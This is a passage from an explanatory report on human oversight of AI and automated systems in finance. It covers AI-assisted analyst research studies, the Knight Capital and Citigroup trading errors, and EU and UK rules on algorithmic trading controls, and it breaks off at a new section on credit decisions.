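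FINRA, the self-regulator that penalised Robinhood, also generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a research report before the firm publishes it. At least two people therefore review an AI's draft before it reaches investors. The rules requiring this human-in-the-loop oversight are two decades older than the AI tools, so banks did not adopt it in response to AI.

Under Regulation AC, an analyst certifies that a report reflects her own views, not that its forecasts are accurate. An analyst who reads a draft, agrees with it and signs has complied even if the forecast turns out badly wrong, but one who signs without reading has not, because she can hardly hold views she hasn't seen. Most of the risk probably comes from analysts who skim the draft, find it plausible and sign. The supervisor can notice an unsupported claim or a missing disclosure, but he doesn't know the company as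 well as the analyst does and seldom has time to rebuild her forecast.

### Where AI enters the work

Banks have published little about how they draft research with AI. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) cite a January 2025 CNBC report that Goldman Sachs had launched an internal assistant to help analysts and bankers retrieve data, build financial models and draft reports. They also interviewed a junior analyst who uses AI every day. He puts data into a knowledge base, asks specific questions about it and gets answers with supporting evidence. He said AI had also sped up his model-building.

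Suppose an analyst covers a kitchen appliance maker that has just published its quarterly results. An AI tool copies the figures into her spreadsheet, compares the company's profit margin with its rivals', summarises what the managers told investors and drafts a three-page report. She checks the figures against the company's filing, then has to decide whether a fall in the margin is temporary. She thinks it isn't, so she cuts her earnings forecast from $4.20 a share to $3.95 and rewrites the paragraph that explains it. She then certifies the report and sends it to her supervisor.

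The analyst's work on the figures is like reviewing loan documents, because each number is either right or wrong and can be checked against a source. Her judgement about the margin can't be checked that way, and the AI draft can influence it, for example by listing four reasons why the fall is temporary and one why it isn't.

Xue and colleagues report a survey by Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) in which 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research and 55% were concerned about accuracy or bias. Only 9% said that AI improved the accuracy of their forecasts.

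### An AI analyst built to beat people

Researchers were testing machines against stock analysts well before generative AI. The best-known test is *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. It is now dated, because its forecasts are from 2001 to 2018 and its models were far simpler than today's.

A January 2022 draft by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describes how they built their "AI analyst". Whenever a human analyst had issued a target price, the program had to predict the price of the same share twelve months ahead, using only public information available up to the day before. They fed it the following:

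- the company's past share prices, returns and earnings, along with measures such as its profitability and investment
- the state of competition in its industry
- economic data such as inflation, interest rates and the oil price
- the tone of its official filings, which software judged partly by counting positive and negative words

They deliberately left out the human analysts' own forecasts.

The program trained on the three years before each forecast, so a 2007 forecast used cases from 2004 to 2006. If the market fell in one of those years, the researchers moved the start of the training period back to three years before the fall. Because the market crashed in 2008, a 2010 forecast used data from 2005 onwards. The final prediction combined a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network designed for sequential data. The first two each use many small decision trees.

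To score the contest, Cao and colleagues measured which forecast was closer to the later price. They worked in logarithms, so that a 10% error counted the same for a $10 share as for a $200 one. With P as the actual price a year later, the AI won if

|AI forecast − log P| < |analyst's forecast − log P|.

If an analyst set a target of $60, the AI predicted $54 and the share ended the year at $56, the AI's prediction counted as more accurate. The draft describes 820,099 such comparisons.

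In the published version, the AI's forecasts were more accurate than the analysts' 54.5% of the time, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), an article from the lead author's university. Over so many forecasts, that result is very unlikely to be luck. But the margin is narrow, and the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the AI was.

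The AI's win also matters less than it seems. In an earlier summary, Cao, Wang and Yang explained that they "kept training and improving the model" until they were confident it could beat analysts. A simple statistical model in the 2022 draft lost about three quarters of its contests. The AI's winning percentage rose from 53.7% in the earlier summary, which covered 2001 to 2016, to 55.9% in the 2022 draft. The finding that a machine could beat the average analyst is sound, but the exact percentage depends on the researchers' choices.

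### Where the analysts won

Analysts tend to be too optimistic about companies, sometimes because their employers want the companies' business. Cao and colleagues used machine learning to predict each analyst's bias and subtract it. After this correction, analysts beat the AI in 46.5% of cases, Maryland Smith Research reports, up from about 45.5%. An even contest would be 50%, so removing bias closed roughly a fifth of the gap (1.0 of 4.5 percentage points). The same calculation gave 69% in the 2022 draft, which suggests that this result is fragile. On the published figures, though, analysts lost mainly because the AI used information better.

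Analysts did better when a company's value lay in intangible assets, which its accounts describe poorly. A drug developer, for example, may depend on its scientists and an unfinished trial, and an analyst who has followed the industry for years can form a view of those scientists. Analysts also had an advantage with companies in financial distress, small companies whose shares seldom trade, and companies in fast-changing industries. Analysts at large brokers beat the AI more often than others did, probably because they had more help. The AI did best when a company published a lot of information.

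Distressed companies are hard to assess for a model trained on a few recent years. If only a handful of companies in the training data came close to bankruptcy, the model has little basis for predicting whether the next one will find a lender. Cao and colleagues also attributed the difficulty to a lack of reasoning in the models of the time. That explanation applies less now, since current language models can read a loan agreement and work out when the company will run short of cash. People may therefore no longer have the same advantages.

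### Combining forecasts without a reviewer

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' already published forecasts to the information that the AI received, and called the result "Man + Machine". Despite its name, it is another statistical model, which calculated how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts. Nobody read the AI's forecast and decided whether to change it.

| Contest | Winner's share |
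|---|---|
| AI alone against analysts | AI, 54.5% |
| Combined model against AI alone | Combined model, 54.8% |
| Combined model against analysts | Combined model, 57.8% |

The 54.8% comes from a summary of the published paper by the investment firm Alpha Architect. The 57.8% comes from *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023), an article the researchers wrote before the paper was published, so the final figure may differ slightly.

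Combining AI and analyst forecasts can beat either alone because their errors partly cancel out. If the two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, s, and the correlation between the errors is r, the average of the forecasts has a typical error of s × √((1 + r)/2). For example, if both are typically off by 20% and r is 0.5, the average is typically off by about 17%. If r is 1, both always make the same error, so averaging doesn't help. Cao and colleagues' model was more flexible than an average because it could learn to rely more on analysts when the company was small or had many intangible assets.

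The combined model did even more to prevent very bad forecasts. In the 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues defined an extreme error as one larger than 90% of all analysts' errors on the same company over the past three years. In the published version, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. If an analyst set an absurd target, the model could give it little weight because it had plenty of other information. When the AI went badly wrong, adding the analysts' forecasts often didn't help, perhaps because the analysts were wrong about the same companies or the model gave their forecasts too little weight.

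### FactSet's AI launch as a natural experiment

Banks usually combine analysts and AI the other way round. Software gives an analyst information, and she decides what to make of it. Xue and colleagues studied this arrangement in a paper they first circulated in 2025 and revised in September 2026.

FactSet sells financial data to analysts, mostly at smaller brokers that find its competitor Bloomberg expensive. On 14 December 2023 it introduced Mercury, which uses language models to search FactSet's databases. An analyst can ask in plain English which companies in an industry have growing debts, and Mercury returns figures, charts and an explanation. It can also make presentations. Existing subscribers got Mercury at no extra charge. Its launch was what economists call a natural experiment, because many analysts gained access to the same AI at the same time, for reasons unrelated to how well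 they were forecasting.

Xue and colleagues collected 162,862 reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those that contained a new earnings forecast, came from analysts who published both before and after the launch, and matched a standard database of forecasts. They counted each report once for every company it covered, which gave 46,853 report-company pairs covering 2,443 companies, from 413 teams at 21 brokers. JPMorgan published more than a third of the reports.

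A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each report and counted its distinct sources, topics and methods of analysis. Two students checked its work on 198 passages. By the stricter of their judgements, it had missed or misidentified about 3% of sources, 11% of topics and 9% of methods.

Analysts normally name the source of their data under a table or chart, so Xue and colleagues could see which reports used FactSet. They compared how those reports and others changed after the launch, a method called difference-in-differences. The average FactSet report cited about 19 sources before the launch and 24 afterwards, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, about five sources. If a busy year had led all analysts to cite more sources, the increase would appear in both groups and cancel out.

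The full calculation has the form

y = α + δ(FactSet × Post) + λ FactSet + controls + fixed effects.

Here y is the outcome, such as the number of sources. FactSet is 1 if the report cites FactSet and 0 if not, and Post is 1 after the launch. The coefficient λ measures the usual difference between FactSet reports and others, and δ measures how much that difference changed after the launch. The fixed effects remove anything specific to an analyst, a publication date, a company in a given year or a broker in a given year, so a talented analyst or a turbulent year at one company shouldn't distort the result.

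| Outcome | Change in FactSet reports relative to others |
|---|---|
| Distinct sources | 26% more |
| Topics | 24% more |
| Methods of analysis | 21% more |
| Published within three days of company results | 3.3 percentage points more often |
| Relative forecast accuracy | 0.157 standard deviations lower |
| Abnormal trading around publication | Lower, by 21% of the sample average |

The reports became richer and somewhat faster, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. Investors also traded less when the reports came out. That may mean investors found the reports less useful, though a report can be right without giving them a reason to trade.

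### How large a fall of 0.157 is

Xue and colleagues measured an analyst's relative accuracy by taking the median error of all analysts who had covered the company in the previous 90 days, subtracting the analyst's own error, and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the analysts varied. Suppose a company earns $4.00 a share and an analyst had forecast $4.08, an error of 8 cents. If the median error is 10 cents and the standard deviation is 4 cents, her score is (10 − 8)/4, or 0.5. A fall of 0.157 in her score would mean an increase of about 0.6 cents in her error.

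A fall of this size hardly matters for one forecast, but it is about a third of the average score in the whole sample, which was only 0.435. That average was above zero partly because new forecasts use fresher information than the older ones they are compared with.

### Too much to read

Xue and colleagues attribute the decline to limited human attention. Mercury finds material quickly, but the analyst still has to check it, decide what matters and turn it into one number. If this explanation is right, the decline should be larger among analysts with less time for each company, which the researchers tested in three ways.

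| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of team (small means heavier) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| New forecasts for two or more companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

All three declines in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of the changes in the right column is. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between the two groups is significant at the usual 5% level only for the number of companies followed, and Xue and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is more lenient. Still, the difference is in the same direction on all three measures.

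Lack of time might explain this. Analysts in the sample followed 22 companies on average. An analyst who had four hours to finish reports on four companies, each with 19 sources, could spend a little over three minutes on each source. With 24 sources per report, she would have two and a half minutes. If she had only one company to cover in those four hours, she would have ten minutes for each of the 24 sources, and the extra material might do her no harm.

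Analysts with lighter workloads had time to use the new information and produced richer reports, but their forecasts did not become significantly more accurate.

Xue and colleagues also looked for signs of conflicting evidence. GPT-4o-mini had labelled each item in a report according to whether it pointed to higher earnings, lower earnings or neither. The items agreed less with one another in FactSet reports after the launch, and reports with more disagreement had less accurate forecasts. The measure of disagreement rose by 0.016, and each one-unit increase was associated with a 0.256 loss in accuracy. The rise in disagreement would therefore explain a loss of only 0.004, less than 3% of the 0.157 decline in accuracy. Conflicting evidence may still have made the analysts' job harder in ways that this measure misses.

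### The machine that did not get worse

Bad information could produce the same pattern. If Mercury's output had contained made-up figures, analysts with little time would have been the least likely to notice. To separate the two explanations, Xue and colleagues gave the contents of the reports to a machine, which isn't affected by fatigue.

They trained a random forest to predict earnings from 66 numbers per report. Forty-eight described the report's contents, such as how many of its charts strongly indicated higher earnings. The other 18 covered the company's past results and other characteristics, and other analysts' recent forecasts. They trained the model on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. Each split kept all reports on the same company in the same year together, so the model couldn't learn the answer from one report and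 use it on another.

The machine's typical error was about 14% smaller than the analysts'. Its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch (the change was +0.018, which is not significant), while the analysts' accuracy on the same test data fell by 0.100. The machine's accuracy did not fall for overloaded analysts' reports either. Xue and colleagues concluded that the information was still good and that people had failed to make full use of it.

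This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. The machine learned from data across the whole period, including reports written later than those it was tested on, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped it. It could also have relied mainly on past earnings and other analysts' forecasts, in which case it would have stayed accurate even if the reports had contained no useful information. A separate test partly answers that second objection, since positive and negative evidence in the FactSet reports predicted later changes in earnings equally well before and after the launch.

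Xue and colleagues also checked whether the reports were padded or rushed. The reports did not become more repetitive or harder to read, and accuracy fell no more for those published within three days of company results. They took this last finding as evidence against a lack of human review, but it does not rule that out. An analyst could publish two weeks after the results and still have accepted the AI's material without checking it, which would be automation bias.

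### FactSet citations and AI use

No one recorded which analysts used Mercury, FactSet's AI. Xue and colleagues know only whether a report cited FactSet, and an analyst can take a share price from FactSet without using Mercury. Analysts who cited Bloomberg may have used ChatGPT or their bank's own assistant. The study therefore measures the effect of using FactSet after it added AI, not the effect of using AI.

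Several facts support the substitution. The number of sources, topics and methods jumped in the first quarter of 2024, with little sign of a trend beforehand. Reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, whose comparable AI tools arrived later, showed no such jump. Software that detects AI writing also flagged more of the FactSet reports after the launch.

Other facts raise doubts. FactSet's share of reports doubled from about 25% to 50%, so many of the later reports came from analysts who were using it more than before and may have differed in other ways. Xue and colleagues compared reports by the same analyst to limit this problem, but an analyst might still choose FactSet for particular kinds of report. They also mention that FactSet's preview programme for AI products had just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year. That is few for a company with thousands of clients,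 although all 21 brokers in the study could have been in the programme.

Xue and colleagues argue that these mix-ups make their estimates too small, because some analysts counted as AI users didn't use it and some counted as non-users did. That holds if all AI tools have the same effect. But if ChatGPT made the other analysts more accurate while Mercury did nothing, the FactSet analysts' relative accuracy would fall even though their own accuracy hadn't changed. The study can't rule this out, because it measures accuracy relative to other analysts.

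### Who does the combining

The two studies reached different results about pairing people with AI, but in both, software was better than people at turning many pieces of information into one forecast. Cao and colleagues, who found that people and machines forecast better together, used a machine to combine the evidence, and it could weigh hundreds of thousands of human forecasts without tiring. The analysts studied by Xue and colleagues, who became less accurate with an AI tool, had to combine the information themselves, often for several companies on the same day.

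The two studies also looked at different forecasts (share prices in one study and earnings in the other) and used different measures. Cao and colleagues asked whether people add information that a machine lacks, and found that they do. Xue and colleagues asked whether analysts forecast better when a machine gives them more information. A bank could consistently accept both answers and have its analysts send their forecasts to a model instead of receiving longer drafts from one.

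Cao and colleagues found one case in which people made good use of a machine's output. During the period they studied, data companies began to sell information such as satellite images of shops' car parks, which software has to process before an analyst can use it. The published study found that once this information became available for a company, the analysts covering it caught up with the AI if their employers had built up AI capabilities. Those employers had probably hired specialists who turned the images into short, usable information such as an estimate of sales. Mercury's users got more material but, as far as anyone knows, had no specialist to condense it.

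### Evidence that AI improves forecasts

Other recent work is more favourable to AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Information Processing* (2025), Bertomeu, Liu and colleagues used Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT to study how losing it affected analysts there. Xue and colleagues cite the results as evidence that having ChatGPT improves forecasts. They explain the difference by saying that analysts mostly use ChatGPT to shorten routine work, such as summarising a long document, which leaves them more time to think, whereas Mercury gives them more to think about. This is plausible and fits the finding about workloads, but neither study measured how analysts spent their time. Xue and colleagues also cite Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that AI improved returns at investment firms.

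Language models can also pick shares. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with a simple question, a structured request and an instruction to reason step by step. The models got financial concepts wrong, carried errors forward and used outdated or invented information, but with suitable guidance and supervision they could beat the market. They also forecast better when given official company filings. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the result still supports oversight by people with the time and knowledge to do it.

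A reviewer may have the same weakness as the model. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecast that recent trends in share prices will continue, although individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. The forecasts were also too optimistic and too confident. Human investors extrapolate in a similar way, so an analyst who reads an optimistic draft about a share that has just risen may make the same mistake as the AI and approve the draft in good faith.

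### Saving the analyst's attention

Xue and colleagues suggest limiting how many companies an analyst handles at once and strengthening review when the AI finds conflicting evidence. They don't recommend that banks use less AI, but they do suggest designing tools that rank and reconcile information instead of just returning more of it. For the appliance company, such a tool might put the fall in the profit margin at the top, show the two best arguments on each side and leave the other twenty items in an appendix.

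The vendors may already be moving in this direction. FactSet built Mercury into a larger product in November 2024, just after the study's data ends, and Bloomberg introduced an AI agent for its terminals in February 2026. An agent that checks its own sources could save analysts a lot of work, but it could also produce long drafts so quickly that they have more to review. The study covers only about the first ten months of an early tool, so its results aren't enough to predict which will happen.

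Cao and colleagues' results suggest that AI could also be used to check analysts' forecasts. Before an analyst signs her report, a model makes its own forecast from public data. If she forecasts earnings of $3.95 a share and the model forecasts $3.90, nothing happens. If the model forecasts $2.80, her supervisor asks her to explain the difference. She may have a good reason, particularly if the company has many intangible assets or is close to bankruptcy, and then her forecast stands. This would focus the supervisor's limited time on the reports most likely to contain a large error. The combined model's success with extreme errors suggests that the check could catch many large errors, but it would miss those that the analyst and the model share.

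## Knight Capital and Citigroup: stopping automated trades

An analyst can spend an hour reviewing an AI's draft before signing it, but nobody can review each trade when software can complete more than a thousand in a second. Financial firms had automated much of their trading well before generative AI. The usual example is Goldman Sachs, which supposedly went from about 600 share traders to two.

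### Goldman's 600 traders

The figure comes from Marty Chavez, then Goldman's deputy chief financial officer, who spoke at a Harvard symposium in January 2017. Harvard SEAS's *An economy of algorithms* quotes him as saying that the bank had "600 humans making markets in U.S. stocks" in 2000 and now had "two people and a lot of software". A market maker offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices and earns the difference. MIT Technology Review (2017) spread the number but described the 600 as traders on the New York cash equities desk who carried out large clients' orders.

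Goldman's executives have not always given the same numbers. Credit Suisse analysts who spoke with Chavez in 2015 put the remaining traders at fewer than ten, according to Business Insider's *One statistic perfectly encapsulates the impact of technology on Wall Street jobs* (2015). David Solomon, the bank's president, said in Bloomberg's *Goldman Trading Desk That Once Had 500 People Is Down to Three* (2018) that 500 market makers had been reduced to three. The number of traders evidently fell sharply, but these figures come from managers' remarks, not published headcounts.

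The comparison leaves out the people who run the software. MIT Technology Review reported that 200 engineers supported the automated trading programs. If all of them worked on this desk, the number of people fell by about two thirds. Goldman also bought and sold parts of the business. In 2000 it acquired Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, which Goldman Sachs describes as the largest specialist (a kind of market maker) on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2014 it sold its market-making post on the exchange floor to a Dutch firm, IMC, and Business Wire's *IMC Financial Markets to Become Designated Market Maker on the NYSE* says Goldman's team was expected to move there too. Those jobs changed employer, but it is unclear whether the 600 included any of them. Chavez joked about the space the 600 had left at headquarters, which suggests that most did not work on the exchange floor.

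Regulation as well as technology gave firms a reason to automate. Financial Advisor's *Wall Street's Big Banks Waging All-Out Technological Arms Race* cites a 2001 rule that made exchanges quote prices in pennies instead of fractions of a dollar, which reduced market makers' profit on each trade.

### The old code on Knight's eighth server

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a program it had stopped using nine years earlier started running again. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's software was conventional code, not AI.

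Knight sent orders to the market through a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders for different exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. As the exchanges filled the child orders, the software counted the shares and stopped sending orders when the count reached 1,000.

Power Peg, an old function in the router, had once worked this way. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete, but this did no harm while the function was switched off.

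In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that would begin on 1 August. The code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code. A technician began installing it on 27 July but missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check, in effect maker-checker for software, could have averted the event.

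### Ninety-seven emails and 45 minutes

Knight had one more chance to find the mistake. Some of that day's orders were for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 a.m. they caused an internal system to email a group of employees the error "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

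Before the open, Knight had also received 212 small customer orders for the opening auction. Power Peg handled them, starting on the eighth server, and once trading began, it sent out child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers already had their shares but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second, buying and selling 397 million shares, an average of 1.9 million for each customer order.

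Senior staff saw within minutes that something was wrong, because positions were piling up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

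The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. The team suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that had been working correctly. New orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, and at that pace an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within the first second. The orders also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

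### The market access rule

The SEC's market access rule already required Knight to have controls meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011. It covers any broker that sends orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for itself.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Controls that stop orders before a customer or the firm exceeds a preset credit or capital limit | A screen that showed positions after the trades |
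| Controls that stop orders of the wrong price or size, and duplicates | Checks before orders reached the router, but inadequate ones on what came out |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider a fault in the router |
| Yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

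The rule gives people a role closer to human-in-command and does not require them to approve orders. Knight's staff performed that role badly. The compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one functioned, but did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

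Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, and the loss gave other brokers a far stronger reason to check their routers. The SEC also required Knight to hire a consultant to examine, among other things, how its firm-wide limits connected to its order systems and how staff should respond to incidents, but it did not ask for more people to approve trades.

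### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated and fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the trade, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of the firm's controls.

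On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. A Citigroup trader set out to offset part of the bank's resulting risk by selling a basket of the European shares in the index. The software for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

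The trader checked the value before continuing, but used a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the $58 million sale the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Hard blocks, which are limits a trader cannot override, produced 65 of the warnings, and soft blocks, which a trader can override, produced the other 646. The warning about the size of the whole basket should have been the most useful, but because of the missing price, it showed only that the value "cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

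The hard blocks had cancelled the orders worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The rest went to an algorithm that divides each order into small pieces and sells them over the day.

| What happened to the basket | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
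| Algorithm began to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and might have lost much more if the trader had happened to choose an algorithm that sold everything at once instead of gradually.

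### Who was watching

Three groups could have noticed the error. The team that normally monitored the bank's own automated orders was on leave, and eight minutes before the trade it had handed its work to a desk that mostly served clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Instead, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling.

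A separate risk team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and when nobody answered, it waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a screen showing the desk's overall risk. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in the market's favour, but it showed one of $800 million against the market, which was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and about three minutes.

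The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a client's matching buy and sell orders for the same shares because the orders were too large. Citigroup's staff resubmitted part of the buy order but did not see the alert about the sell order until the auction had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Their monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size, so an alert about a huge order could come after trivial ones.

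The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The total of £61.6 million exceeded the trading loss.

### The limit that each firm had elsewhere

At Knight, nobody saw the extra orders before they went to the market, and the firm had no effective way to stop the system from sending them. At Citigroup, the trader entered the basket, saw the warnings and confirmed the order, but the bank had no absolute limit on the total that one person could send.

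Both firms already had the missing control in another part of the business. One of Knight's trading groups used software that shut down certain strategies automatically when their losses passed a limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the London trade. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order.

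Citigroup added that block to the London system 11 days after the trade. It also cut the limit for each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and blocked orders larger than 95% of a stock's normal daily trading volume. Another control suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far. Citigroup had loosened that threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and did not review it for two years. After the trade, the firm restored the 5% threshold.

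A second approver might have stopped the $444 billion order, since even a hurried colleague would probably have noticed $196 billion in the last box. But Citigroup's mistaken payments, described in a later section, got past people whose job was to check them. A hard block doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, and staff can't click through it as they can a warning.

A firm must set a hard block high enough to allow genuine trades, so it can miss smaller errors. If the trader had typed an extra zero and ordered $580 million of shares, the new $4 billion block would have let the basket through. Tighter limits on individual stocks might have stopped some of it, but the soft blocks, the staff and the trader would have had to catch the rest.

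### Why people do not approve each order

Approving Knight's 4 million trades at ten seconds each would have taken one person about 11,000 hours, or six years of work. Many orders also lose their purpose if they are delayed. If an algorithm offers shares at $20.01 because buyers are paying that now, the price may have changed by the time a supervisor responds.

A person can sensibly approve the larger instruction, such as "sell this basket by the end of the day", and leave the smaller child orders to the machine, as Citigroup's trader did. The firm then needs controls on the machine that work without anyone watching. A price collar rejects orders too far from the market price, and limits on value and volume reject orders that are too large. A cap on messages stops a program that floods an exchange. A limit on repetition stops a strategy that keeps repeating the same action. This last control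 comes closest to addressing Knight's problem, because each of its child orders was probably small enough to look normal.

Firms need several size limits because no fixed dollar limit suits every stock. Suppose $5 million of a small company's shares change hands on a normal day. A $250 million limit would almost never stop an order in that stock, but a limit set at 95% of normal daily trading would stop any order above $4.75 million. For a very large company, the fixed limit may be the lower of the two.

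Staff monitor the firm's total positions and alerts to catch problems that the limits miss, which is human-on-the-loop oversight. They can use a kill switch if the numbers make no sense. In trading, a kill switch cancels only unfilled orders, so it helps more the sooner someone uses it. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes instead of 45, and positions had grown evenly, it would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. It would still have lost money, but probably a small fraction of the $460 million it actually lost.

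To stop automated trades, an employee has to be willing to halt the firm's business on incomplete evidence. Knight's staff could see that the positions were wrong but not why, and they spent their time looking for the cause. Clear instructions to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have helped more than better diagnosis.

### The rules now

The US market access rule applies to orders from any kind of software, so a broker that uses AI needs the same limits that Knight needed.

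The EU uses a detailed set of standards called RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists its main requirements as a yearly self-assessment, tests with each exchange, stress tests and a kill switch that can withdraw unfilled orders immediately. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Some had not recorded who was responsible for those controls, and at some the compliance staff understood them poorly. The review created no new requirements.

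The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February, following a joint review by national regulators after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. ESMA does not name Citigroup, but the year and region match those of the bank's trade. Most firms in the review had suitable controls, though practices varied and were not always robust.

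EU law defines algorithmic trading partly by "limited or no human intervention". In its briefing, ESMA says that trading is still algorithmic when a trader authorises every order, if a computer has determined the price, timing or quantity. The firm therefore needs the full set of controls.

ESMA's guidance on blocks, in the copy published by the Dutch regulator AFM, comes close to describing what Citigroup lacked. Firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as one. Traders must not split an order to get round a block, and changing a limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended, and ESMA suggests requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup this would have helped only if the system had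 asked for the right detail. A trader who had to retype the quantity might have entered 58 million again, but one who had to type the total in dollars would have entered a figure thousands of times smaller than the order's actual value.

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU's main law on financial markets mentions AI. AFM's copy shows how ESMA applies the existing rules to AI. Regulators should check that firms consider AI in their yearly self-assessment, and firms should be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA is also concerned about gradual change. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which may include retraining a machine-learning model, but a series of small adjustments might never trigger a test. For example, if a model's typical order grew by 3% with each weekly retraining, it would be more than four and a half times as large after a year. A hard block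 on order size would still cap this growth, provided nobody had raised the limit to accommodate it.

The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading among its high-risk uses, which carry the strictest duties, though the list is subject to yearly review. ESMA stated when it published its briefing that the document is not binding. The recent UK and EU documents clarify existing duties for AI-driven trading without adding new ones, and neither calls for a person to approve each order.

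## Credit decisions and the right to a human reviewer

A bank can ask an employee to read a loan application, whereas nobody could have approved each of the 4 million trades that Knight Capital's router made. In the EU, an applicant can often insist on this, because data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether the employee decides any better than the software.

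### From application to decision

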